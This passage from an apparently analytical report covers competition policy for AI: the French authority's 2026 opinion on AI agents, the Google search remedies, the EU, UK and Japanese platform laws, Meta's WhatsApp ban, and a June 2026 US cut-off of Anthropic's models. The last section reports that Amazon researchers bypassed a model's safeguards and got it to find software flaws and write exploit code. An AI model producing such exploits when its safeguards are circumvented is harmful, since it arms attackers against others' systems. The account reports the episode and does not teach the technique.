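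BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, argued that smaller companies often need partnerships to compete, and that early enforcement could discourage investment. It considered existing law sufficient. Portugal's competition authority was more worried that incumbents would get exclusive access to key inputs or share them only with their partners. Both contributions appear in the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025).

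The examples of OpenAI and Anthropic support BIAC's case for investment. Both needed far more money than most start-ups, and both now compete with the companies that supplied it. But a developer can raise such money without giving the investor exclusive rights. Anthropic, for example, raised billions from Amazon while also buying computing power from Google.

Exclusivity was the part of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI most likely to harm competition. Other cloud providers could not freely sell access to OpenAI's models until April 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg credits this exclusivity with helping Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom. But the effect may have been limited. In early 2025 the CMA provisionally found that access to particular models had not yet been a strong reason for customers to choose one cloud over another.

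No British or German review got as far as measuring how Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI affected competition, so merger law did not establish that the partnership was harmless. An authority that examined the deal in 2019 would have found a research group with no product on the British market, and would have had little reason to stop it. By the time ChatGPT made the partnership important, the chance to review the original investment had passed. The law therefore failed to provide a review when one would have been useful, though the review might well have cleared the deal.

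Scrutiny may still have changed the companies' behaviour. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 and relaxed its control over OpenAI's computing supply in January 2025, both while the CMA was investigating. OpenAI's rapidly growing need for computing power could also explain the second change, alone or together with the scrutiny.

Governments could let authorities review any large increase in an investor's influence, or reopen an old deal when a start-up becomes important. This would close the gap in review between material influence and control, but investors would face years of uncertainty and might put less money into new developers. EU merger law has an even larger gap because it applies only when an investor gains decisive influence.

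Ordinary competition law may suit these partnerships better because it can target a harmful term without undoing the investment. Japan's Fair Trade Commission told the OECD that a firm with a strong position in computing power could break the country's Antimonopoly Act by restricting access in a way that shuts out competitors. An authority could use such a law against exclusive hosting or a contract that stops a developer from offering a better model on its own service. It would first have to prove harm, which is difficult when the companies rewrite their contracts every few months.

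## The French competition authority's 2026 inquiry into AI agents

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry into AI agents on 8 January 2026 on its own initiative. A competition authority can study a whole sector in this way without a merger or a suspected offence. Its conclusions are in *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (Opinion 26-A-05). Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority announced inquiry into competitive functioning of conversational agent sector* gives two of the reasons for the inquiry: the number of users in France had grown by more than 60 percent in 2024, and the market was increasingly concentrated around a few companies.

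In 2024, the authority examined the upstream part of the industry, including computing power and model training. Its 2026 inquiry looked at the products people use. It defined "AI agent" broadly, to include chatbots that only answer questions as well as systems that carry out tasks, so many of its figures describe chatbots. The inquiry did not cover the relationship between agents and search engines.

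A public consultation from 29 January to 6 March drew about 40 responses. Its questions about shopping included how agents earn money, which technical standards they use and whether they might collude on prices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority closes consultation on inquiry into competitive functioning*. Respondents included ICLE, a research centre that applies economic analysis to regulation. The authority also held a hearing with companies such as Google, OpenAI and the online retailer Cdiscount, and consulted its Italian, British and American counterparts. The opinion quotes many of the responses anonymously, so readers often cannot tell whether a complaint about a company comes from one of its rivals.

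### Three companies with 84 percent of the sector

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 percent of the global AI agent sector in May 2026, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower cited by the Autorité de la concurrence. The opinion does not state whether this is a share of users, visits or something else, but the sector is highly concentrated whatever the unit. Even if the three companies had equal shares of 28 percent, they alone would give a concentration index of 2,352, above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market, and any unequal split would make the index higher.

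The index for models on OpenRouter is only about 1,150, but OpenRouter serves software developers, who pay by the token. Prices range from a few cents to tens of dollars per million tokens, so a developer can save a lot of money by sending simple tasks to a cheap model. Most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini, by contrast, have the free version, so a cheaper model elsewhere gives them no reason to switch.

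Measuring traffic also gives a different result from counting users. Agentic tasks can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary ones, according to research cited in the opinion. One programmer giving an agent such a task may therefore generate as much traffic as 1,000 people each asking a chatbot a question. A company could have most of the world's chatbot users and still account for a small share of the traffic on OpenRouter.

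The authority's analysis also suggests why the consumer market could stay concentrated even as the supply of models becomes more competitive. As the best models become more alike, companies compete more on the product built around the model and on how they reach users. Launching an agent is fairly easy, because a start-up can download an open-weight model or rent one of the more than 100 models on Amazon's cloud marketplace. Expanding is harder, because the start-up has to find users, get access to good data and pay for computing power every time somebody uses the product. According to one study cited in the opinion, a complex agent task costs an average of $1.20 in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single answer in 2023.

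Customers are not necessarily stuck with these three companies, since many people use several agents. OpenAI and Anthropic also grew large without owning a phone operating system or an office suite. The authority took the 84 percent figure from a news article whose headline was about ChatGPT losing its majority of the market for the first time.

### What the shopping test found

Between 20 and 30 May, the authority put 350 shopping questions to both ChatGPT and Gemini: 100 each on electronics, household appliances and transport, and 50 on hotels. It followed each electronics and appliance question with another asking what the recommended products cost at French retailers, which brought the total to 550. It generated the questions automatically and sent them through the companies' programming interfaces with web search switched on. It recorded which websites each agent consulted and which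 it cited, and published the data and code.

The two agents relied on very different parts of the web. The table combines results from the opinion with annex figures reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Site consulted most often for recommendations | Reddit (87% of questions) | YouTube (19%) |
| Site consulted most often for prices | Reddit (49%) | Idealo, a price comparison site (87%) |
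| Different sites cited for 100 transport questions | 42 | 112 |
| Different sites cited for 50 hotel questions | 152 | 276 |

The sites an agent consults can differ greatly from those it shows the user. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87 percent of the initial questions but cited it in only 1 percent of its answers, PPC Land reports. A shopper would therefore rarely learn that Reddit users' opinions might have influenced a recommendation. ChatGPT also often translated French questions into English before searching, which helps explain why many of its sources were in English. This could disadvantage French retailers whose product pages are only in French.

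The Autorité de la concurrence warns that the results are not statistically significant. The test measured only which sources the agents used, not whether they recommended good products or low prices, or favoured their developers' own services. Google's Gemini, for example, often used YouTube, which Google owns, but YouTube also has many product reviews, so this is not evidence of favouritism. The authority accessed the agents through programming interfaces, so they had no history of earlier conversations with a customer. Such a history could change their recommendations.

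### How an agent could steer a purchase

When the authority published its opinion, agents in France could recommend a product but could not complete a purchase on their own. The customer still had to pay on the shop's website. The authority's concerns about automated shopping are therefore forecasts, based largely on what companies told it.

One respondent described an agent that notices a user's running shoes have covered 800 kilometres, finds the new model on sale and asks permission to buy it. The example can illustrate all four main sources of power that the authority identified.

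Default placement helps determine which AI agent people use, because they may simply choose the one already on their phone. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, which more than seven in ten smartphone owners in a French survey use. But default placement doesn't guarantee success. OpenAI was reportedly disappointed by how few customers it gained when Apple built ChatGPT into its Siri assistant.

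The agent's ranking then determines which shoes the runner sees. An agent may show only about three products, far fewer than a page of search results. Retailers told the authority that they struggle to understand how agents choose. An agent could recommend a pair because its developer has a deal with the shop, while the runner believes the advice is neutral. Developers replied that they keep advertisements technically separate from answers, but the authority did not find the same separation for commercial partnerships.

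The runner's data makes it harder to switch agents. The old agent may have stored the runner's shoe size, weekly distance and past injuries, and a new agent would have to collect all this from scratch. Anthropic and Google have introduced tools that let users ask their old agent for a summary of the information it holds about them and paste the answer into the new one. These tools help people who want to switch completely, but not those who want to use two agents side by side. The old agent's developer could also block such requests.

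Rivals also face unequal technical integration. A phone's built-in agent may have access to its sensors and notifications, while a competitor's app may not, and so may never detect, for example, that the user's shoes are worn. Online shops can also block agents, as Amazon has done with those from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity. In March 2026 an American court ordered Perplexity to stop shopping on Amazon for its users, but the order was on hold pending appeal when the authority published its opinion. Amazon says it needs to identify agents to protect its customers' data and shopping experience, while Perplexity says Amazon wants to protect its advertising revenue. Both could be true, since an agent uses the customer's account but doesn't look at the advertisements.

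Repeat purchases could make a poor recommendation more costly. Suppose the agent buys the same €120 shoes twice a year without checking for alternatives, although an equally good pair costs €100. After five years the runner has paid €200 too much, and the cheaper brand has lost ten chances to make a sale. Shops already offer automatic reordering, but agents could extend it to many more products. If a commercial deal influenced the agent's first choice, the deal would also influence every reorder.

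Retailers also worry about losing contact with their customers. Agents currently account for less than 5 percent of retailers' traffic in France, but some respondents expect that share to reach almost 25 percent by 2030. If an agent handled the whole purchase, retailers would learn much less about what customers looked at before buying. But retailers had similar fears about search engines and price comparison sites, and about 48 percent of visitors to French shopping sites still came directly in the first half of 2024.

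News publishers may have more to lose. Agents provide less than 1 percent of their traffic, compared with about 20 percent from Google's search and news services. An agent can use a newspaper's reporting to answer a question without sending the reader to the newspaper's website, which earns money from advertising and subscriptions. If the lost revenue leaves less money for journalism, agents will eventually have fewer reliable sources.

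It is unclear how soon people will let agents shop for them. In a French survey cited in the opinion, 57 percent of respondents gave wanting to stay in full control as a reason for not buying things through an agent. PPC Land reports that only 26 of more than 3 million websites scanned in May 2026 had adopted Google's new standard for purchases by agents. Walmart's early trial of a checkout inside ChatGPT reportedly turned far fewer visits into sales than ordinary links to its website did. This suggests regulators have some time, but large companies could expand quickly once the technology works because they already have hundreds of millions of users.

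### The recommendations and their limits

The authority made six recommendations, most of which rely on existing law or voluntary action.

| Recommendation | Who would act |
|---|---|
| Enforce existing rules fully, prefer guidelines to new laws, and make any new laws at EU level | EU and national regulators |
| Watch large technology firms' stakes in rival agent developers, users' ability to replace default agents, and how agents rank services | Competition authorities |
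| Keep cloud marketplaces for AI models open to all developers on fair terms | European Commission and competition authorities |
| Teach people about agents, test the agents and coordinate the regulators | French government and regulators |
| Let rival agents connect to large companies' services, and let users take their data with them | Companies |
| Keep the technical standards for purchases by agents open | Companies and standards bodies |

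The Autorité de la concurrence discusses five EU laws that could apply to agents. The Digital Markets Act could open the largest platforms to rival agents, though the European Commission had not yet designated any AI service under it. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to label advertisements clearly, which would help users tell paid recommendations from unpaid ones. The General Data Protection Regulation limits how companies use personal data and restricts significant decisions made without human involvement. The Data Act makes it easier to switch cloud providers, and the AI Act sets requirements for safety and fundamental rights. Competition authorities can also impose interim measures, which make a company suspend a practice while they investigate it.

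The recommendation on moving data between agents is among the weakest because it is voluntary, and a leading developer has little reason to make it easier for its customers to leave. Smaller rivals have more to gain, but they cannot make the leader cooperate.

Existing law might be more useful against misleading prices. In 2026 some developers stopped charging businesses a flat fee and began charging by use, which could double or triple a customer's bill. The authority accepts that higher running costs can justify such a change, but warns that attracting businesses with a low price and raising it once they depend on the agent could be an abuse.

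The opinion is advisory. The authority did not find that any company had broken the law or order anyone to change a product or contract. To order such changes, it would have to open a case, define the market and prove an infringement. It has said only that it will follow the risks closely. It considers one of them, price collusion between agents, unlikely for now because agents cannot yet negotiate or buy independently.

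Companies disputed parts of the authority's assessment during the consultation. One respondent said competition for users was very strong because consumers could easily switch. Many argued that partnerships with large technology firms help smaller developers reach customers. One agent developer said agents give small shops the same chance as large ones by looking for the product that best fits the customer's request. The range of hotel sites cited in the authority's test is consistent with that claim, but the test did not measure whether small hotels gained any bookings.

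A few respondents wanted new rules for agents, but the great majority preferred to keep the existing regulatory framework, partly because new laws take so long to write. Some warned that the cost of complying with EU rules already favours large companies, which can spread it over more customers. The authority largely agreed with the majority.

The authority published a full English translation on 28 September 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). That was nearly ten weeks before the G7 competition summit in Paris.

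## Stopping platform power from extending into AI: Google Search, WhatsApp and the platform laws

The French authority's inquiry into AI agents ended with advice, but other authorities have issued orders to stop companies that dominate search, phones or messaging from using that position to win the market for AI assistants. The United States sued Google over its past conduct in search, and the judge extended the remedies to Google's AI products. The EU, the United Kingdom and Japan have passed laws that set rules for large platforms in advance. The EU also used an emergency order against Meta, because it thought an ordinary case would take too long.

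### What the court ordered Google to do

For more than a decade, Google paid phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the default on their products. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued in October 2020. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that the deals had illegally protected Google's monopolies in search and in the text ads that appear with the results. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, explains that the deals covered the places where Americans made about half of their searches. Google used data on what people clicked in those searches to improve its results and ads, and the extra revenue helped pay for the next round of deals. Rival search engines received too few searches to improve in the same way.

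Mehta announced the remedies in September 2025 and entered a six-year final judgment in December. Google may still pay to be the default, but it can't demand exclusivity in return, and each contract must end after a year. Its partners can offer a rival search engine, browser or AI product alongside Google's.

The same limits apply to Gemini. Google had asked to be allowed to license Google Maps only to phone makers that also distributed Gemini, arguing that it had no market power in AI. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), because Google could then have repeated with Gemini what it had done with Search. The judgment also covers affiliates such as Google DeepMind, so Google cannot escape it by moving a product to one of them.

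Google must also give "qualified competitors" part of its index of web pages, along with records of which links users click and how long they hover over them. These competitors can also show Google's search results under five-year licences while they build their own technology, though for no more than 40 percent of their queries in the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025).

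To qualify, a company must protect the data, pose no risk to American national security and show every year that it still plans to compete. The court named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that would have no trouble renewing their status. The remedy could therefore help ChatGPT as much as any traditional search engine.

The governments had asked for much more, including a sale of Google's Chrome browser, which accounts for 20 percent of American searches, and a near-total ban on payments for default placement. Mehta refused the ban because it could hurt the companies that receive the payments. Small browser developers depend on them, and phone makers might raise their prices without them.

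Without a payment ban, Google can probably keep most of its default positions. Suppose it earns $100 a year from searches on a phone, while a smaller search engine with weaker ads would earn $60. The smaller company cannot afford to pay the phone maker more than $60 for the default position. Google can offer $61, keep $39 and do the same every year. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that, for this reason, the remedies fail to address the conduct at the center of the case. But the remedies let a phone maker take Google's money and promote ChatGPT too, which may matter more for AI than for search.

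### How AI chatbots affected the ruling

The remedies reach beyond search because of AI chatbots. Mehta found that tens of millions of people use chatbots to get information they previously looked for with a search engine. No witness at the 2023 trial described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing did.

They also made the judge more cautious. If new competitors may soon weaken Google anyway, a court has less to gain from breaking it up and can do more harm by guessing wrong. Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* quotes Mehta's complaint about having to "gaze into a crystal ball".

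Competition from AI only partly explains why Google escaped the most severe outcomes, although Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) presents it as the reason. The Congressional Research Service lists four grounds for refusing to order a sale of Chrome, and none of them depends on AI. The governments had not shown that milder remedies would fail. Google's dominance also owed much to lawful advantages, such as the quality of its search engine. The illegal contracts had not closed off Chrome to rivals, and separating it from the rest of Google would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Google might well have kept Chrome even without competition from chatbots. *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (Melamed, 2025) also defends the decision not to break up Google.

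The evidence that chatbots threatened Google was mixed. An Apple executive testified that searches in its Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's own AI summaries had increased its American searches by 1.5 to 2 percent. Brookings cites a study in which Google handled about 14 billion searches a day in 2024, 373 times as many as ChatGPT. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, which would make Google only about twelve times as large. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as a search, since people also use ChatGPT for tasks such as rewriting an email.

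Mehta called the AI market "highly competitive", citing its many new entrants and their access to capital. But the ruling records OpenAI's estimate that it had about 85 percent of the American market in December 2024. That share alone gives a concentration index of more than 7,200. The market could still have been competitive if customers were willing to switch, and ChatGPT's global share has reportedly fallen below half since then.

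Critics worry more about Google's ability to use its position in search to catch up than about OpenAI's lead. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* notes that the Justice Department initially wanted Google to sell its interests in rival AI companies. Google instead kept its stake in Anthropic.

### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 and asked the court to pause some of the remedies. Mulholland (2026), writing for the company in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, says people use Google because they want to. In its opening brief that May, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google added that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the search engine that gave their users the best experience.

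Google has also warned that rivals could use its data to speed up their AI development in ways that could never really be reversed, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026). The warning is a reason to pause the data sharing until the appeal is over, and it also suggests that the remedy would help rivals.

The Justice Department and the states want the appeals court to revisit the ban on default payments. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google’s Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) supports them. The plaintiffs' cross-appeal, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), concerns those payments and not Chrome. They also defend the decision to cover AI products, which Google disputes. If Google won only that argument, it could sign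 exclusive deals for Gemini while the limits on Search stayed in place.

The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the governments filed that brief on 21 October 2026, six years after they first sued.

### The EU, British and Japanese platform laws

An American court has to connect each remedy to the violation it has found. Mehta refused to make Google show users a choice of search engines, stop favouring its own products, or give publishers more control over how it uses their content. A platform law can impose duties like these on a large company that has not broken any law.

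| | EU: Digital Markets Act | UK: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Japan: smartphone act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules in force | March 2024 | January 2025 | December 2025 |
| How a firm comes under the law | €7.5 billion in annual EU sales or a market value of €75 billion, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU | The CMA finds, after up to nine months, that a large firm has entrenched market power and strategic importance in a digital activity | 40 million monthly users in Japan of an operating system, app store, browser or search engine |
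| Firms designated by the end of 2025 | Alphabet (Google), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft | Apple, Google | Apple, Google |
| What the firm must do | Follow a common list of duties, such as letting users change defaults and giving rivals access to phone functions | Follow rules that the CMA writes for that firm | Allow rival app stores and payment systems, and offer a choice of browser and search engine |
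| Maximum fine for a first offence | 10% of worldwide sales | 10% of worldwide sales | 20% of the relevant sales in Japan |

The EU can designate companies fairly quickly because it uses size thresholds, but the same duties can suit one company better than another. British law lets the CMA write rules to fit each company, but it must first investigate the company and then consult on the rules. Japan's law covers only smartphone software, so it affects an AI assistant mainly when the assistant needs access to a phone.

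None of the three laws was written with chatbots in mind, so regulators have to apply them to AI through older categories such as search engines and operating systems. The CMA's designation of Google Search in October 2025 included the AI answers on the results page but left out the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of those AI answers, a protection much like one Mehta had refused. The same month, the European Commission began specifying how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features that Gemini uses. The French authority recommended, but did not require, that large companies open their services to rival agents.

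### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

In 2018, Meta launched an interface that lets companies connect their computers to WhatsApp, for instance to answer customers' questions. AI developers used it to put assistants such as ChatGPT on WhatsApp, where people could message them. Meta had encouraged such services and given some developers technical help, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*.

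On 15 October 2025, Meta banned services whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant from WhatsApp. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity had to leave, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed.

Italy's competition authority, which had been investigating Meta AI's place in WhatsApp since July 2025, was the first to act, proposing interim measures to suspend the ban. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, the authority argued that developers had an "unrepeatable" opportunity to train their models at this stage of the market, while Meta alone had access to an enormous number of users. In December the authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy, and Meta exempted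 Italian phone numbers from the ban.

The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December, initially for the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). WhatsApp already came under the Digital Markets Act, but the act's main rule for messaging apps is about connecting them to each other. The Commission used ordinary competition law instead. To impose interim measures, it had to show that Meta appeared at first sight to have broken the law and that waiting risked serious and irreparable harm to competition.

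In February, the European Commission told Meta that it intended to act (*Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026). Meta let rivals return to WhatsApp on 4 March, for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, considered the fee too high for competitors to sustain, but gave no figures. At 5 cents per message, for example, a user who received 20 answers a day would cost the developer €30 a month, and most people use the free versions of chatbots. In May, Meta offered a month of free access (Clubic, *ChatGPT est de retour sur WhatsApp, et son accès est complètement gratuit*, 2026).

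That did not satisfy the Commission, which on 9 June gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October, including free access. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). Meta could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual sales if it disobeys (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

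The Commission's case was helped by Meta having previously let the assistants into WhatsApp. If a dominant company has never given rivals access to something, an authority generally has to show that they cannot compete without it. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that this test is easier to meet when the company withdraws access it had granted voluntarily. This could make companies more reluctant to open their platforms.

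Meta mainly argues that developers don't need WhatsApp, because people can find chatbots in app stores, on websites and on their devices. This is fairly convincing for ChatGPT. Tens of millions of people worldwide had used it through WhatsApp, but OpenAI could send them to its own app. A small developer that relies on messaging apps to find its first users has fewer alternatives.

Meta also objects that the order lets "some of the largest companies in the world" use a product for free while many European businesses pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Allowing a modest fee would answer this complaint, but the Commission would then have to decide what price was fair. That could take years, and rivals might leave the market in the meantime.

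According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*, ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July 2026, about six months after leaving, but only in the European Economic Area. The Commission's order came less than eight months after Meta changed its terms, whereas the American case against Google took five years to reach a final judgment. The Commission could act this quickly because it has not yet had to prove an infringement, so it could still decide that Meta did nothing wrong.

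Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The court can suspend interim measures before it decides an appeal, as it did in 2001 for IMS Health, a supplier of data on drug sales. The Commission's measures against Meta were still in force in late 2026. In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

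The best-known beneficiary of the order so far is the company with the most popular chatbot. The order will do more for competition if smaller assistants, such as Poke and Luzia, also gain users through WhatsApp.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act. The act already covers other services from both companies, but their clouds do not meet its user thresholds. A bank that runs its app on Amazon's cloud may count as one customer even if millions of people use the app. The Commission can still designate a service below the thresholds if it finds that businesses depend on the service to reach their customers. It aimed to finish the examination within a year.

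A third, longer inquiry concerns whether the act's rules suit the cloud industry. Many of the rules deal with consumer problems, such as default apps, while cloud customers are more likely to have trouble moving their data, making two providers' services work together, or leaving an unfavourable contract. The CMA had already concluded in July 2025 that it should consider using the British law against the same two companies.

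These inquiries could matter more for AI developers than the rules on phones and search engines, because developers rent most of their computing power from a few cloud providers. Easier switching would strengthen a developer's bargaining position, but it would not create more chips during a shortage or help a developer that has already promised to spend $100 billion with one provider. Europe would also still depend on American cloud providers, a problem that the EU addresses in its separate sovereignty package.

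### The American objection

The American government says that foreign digital rules and taxes unfairly target American companies. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs over them. That August he threatened to impose further tariffs on countries that kept such rules and to limit exports of American chips to them. In December the US trade representative named European companies, including SAP, Siemens and Mistral AI, that could face restrictions in the United States if the EU did not change course.

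Canada had already given up its planned 3 percent tax on large digital companies' revenue from Canadian users. The first payments, covering revenue back to 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and two days later Canada said it would repeal the tax so that the talks could resume, less than two weeks after it had hosted the G7 leaders at Kananaskis. The talks did resume, but Trump ended them again in October over a television advertisement against tariffs.

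The digital services tax that Canada gave up was a revenue measure rather than a competition policy, and such taxes do little to open a market. Canada's retreat still showed other G7 members how much pressure Washington was willing to apply. Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, was in a weaker position than the EU.

The objection has some basis in fact. Five of the seven companies on the EU's list are American, and an American group owns a sixth, Booking. Britain and Japan had designated only Apple and Google by the end of 2025. The thresholds do not depend on nationality, but lawmakers knew which companies would meet them.

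European officials reply that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory and that its rules apply to any company that is large enough. Ribera said EU rules "do not care about nationality" and pointed out that half of the complainants in the WhatsApp case were American AI companies. The argument is strong in this case because the order against Meta helps OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity.

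The Trump administration's conduct also weakens the objection. In October 2026 its Justice Department was still asking for tougher remedies against Google, in a case brought partly to stop the company from extending its power. The administration could answer that an American court had first found that Google broke the law, whereas the Digital Markets Act imposes duties without such a finding. But it has also threatened trade action over EU fines in ordinary competition cases, including one of nearly €3 billion against Google in September 2025, so the lack of a finding is not its only complaint.

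### Whether the rules opened markets or delayed products

ChatGPT's return to WhatsApp is some of the clearest evidence that intervention can open a market. Meta's policy had removed the assistant everywhere, and OpenAI brought it back in the countries covered by the order. The order was made under competition law, so it is not evidence that the Digital Markets Act works. The best evidence for the act comes from browsers. Several small browser makers reported more European users after Apple began offering iPhone owners a choice of browser in March 2024, although they started from very low numbers.

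Opening a phone to rival services has proved harder. According to Mayer Brown's account of the Commission's 2026 review of the act, 56 formal requests to connect with one mobile platform had produced no working technical solution. A rival assistant that needs to read a phone's notifications cannot use its legal right to do so until engineers build the connection.

Some products have also reached Europe late. Apple brought its first AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones. In June 2026 it postponed its new Siri in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act. The Commission rejected the accusation, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*.

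It is hard to tell how much of such a delay the law causes. Apple may have to give rivals access to the functions Siri uses, and doing that safely takes work. But Apple decides when to release its products, and it benefits if European customers blame the law for the wait. A delay hurts people who want the new Siri, but it also gives rival assistants more time to win them over, so the harm to consumers may be smaller than it looks. If rivals still lack access to those functions when the new Siri arrives, though, Europeans will have waited without gaining much competition.

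## The June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models and the Evian summit

People around the world lost access to Anthropic's two best models on 12 June 2026 because the American government had ordered the company to bar foreigners from using them. Apple, by contrast, decided for itself when Europeans would get the new Siri. G7 leaders met in Evian three days after the cut-off, which overshadowed their discussion of AI.

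### The order and the reasons for it

At the start of June, American policy on new models still relied on developers' voluntary participation. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a framework for releasing the most capable models. Developers who joined would give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developers and the government would choose these partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early. The order did not authorise officials to require a licence.

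Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the general public, has strong safeguards that block risky requests about hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. A bank in such a programme can use the model to find flaws in its software before criminals do.

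Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

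The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to identify their users. Such controls could make another cut-off more likely. A company that knew its users' nationalities could obey a similar order without disconnecting Americans, who would then have less reason to complain to their government.

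The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. According to both CyberScoop and Anthropic, its concern was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at this work than all but the most skilled human experts. If the safeguards failed badly enough, anyone with a Fable 5 subscription would in effect be able to use Mythos 5.

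Anthropic replied that the safeguards had not failed badly. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreign hackers could still get elsewhere whatever the order kept from them. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. The government may also have worried less about this bypass than about future ones.

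The order was also poorly matched to the danger. A bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the order treated British hospitals the same as hostile intelligence services. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The government may have used export law simply because it was the quickest tool it had. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

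Some Europeans blamed Anthropic, which had advertised its models as exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Uljan Sharka, who heads the Italian developer Domyn, said American officials "were pushed and forced to take action", The National reports. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" and "woke" company on social media. That remark and the company's earlier quarrel with the Defense Department over autonomous weapons make a political motive possible, but the Amazon report would have given officials a reason to act even without a quarrel.

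### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, first to some American organisations, while the company was still negotiating access for its international partners. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the cut-off.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company promised the American government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It announced no comparable promises to any other government.

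Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). He used the word "approve" even though an executive order issued four weeks earlier did not authorise officials to require approval. Axios also found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the government's concerns about foreigners, and described the rules for AI companies as ad hoc. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

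OpenAI was also affected. In late June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, whom Sobhan (2026) describes as vetted partners in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The government had asked for this limit without issuing an export-control order.

### Why the cut-off changed the argument

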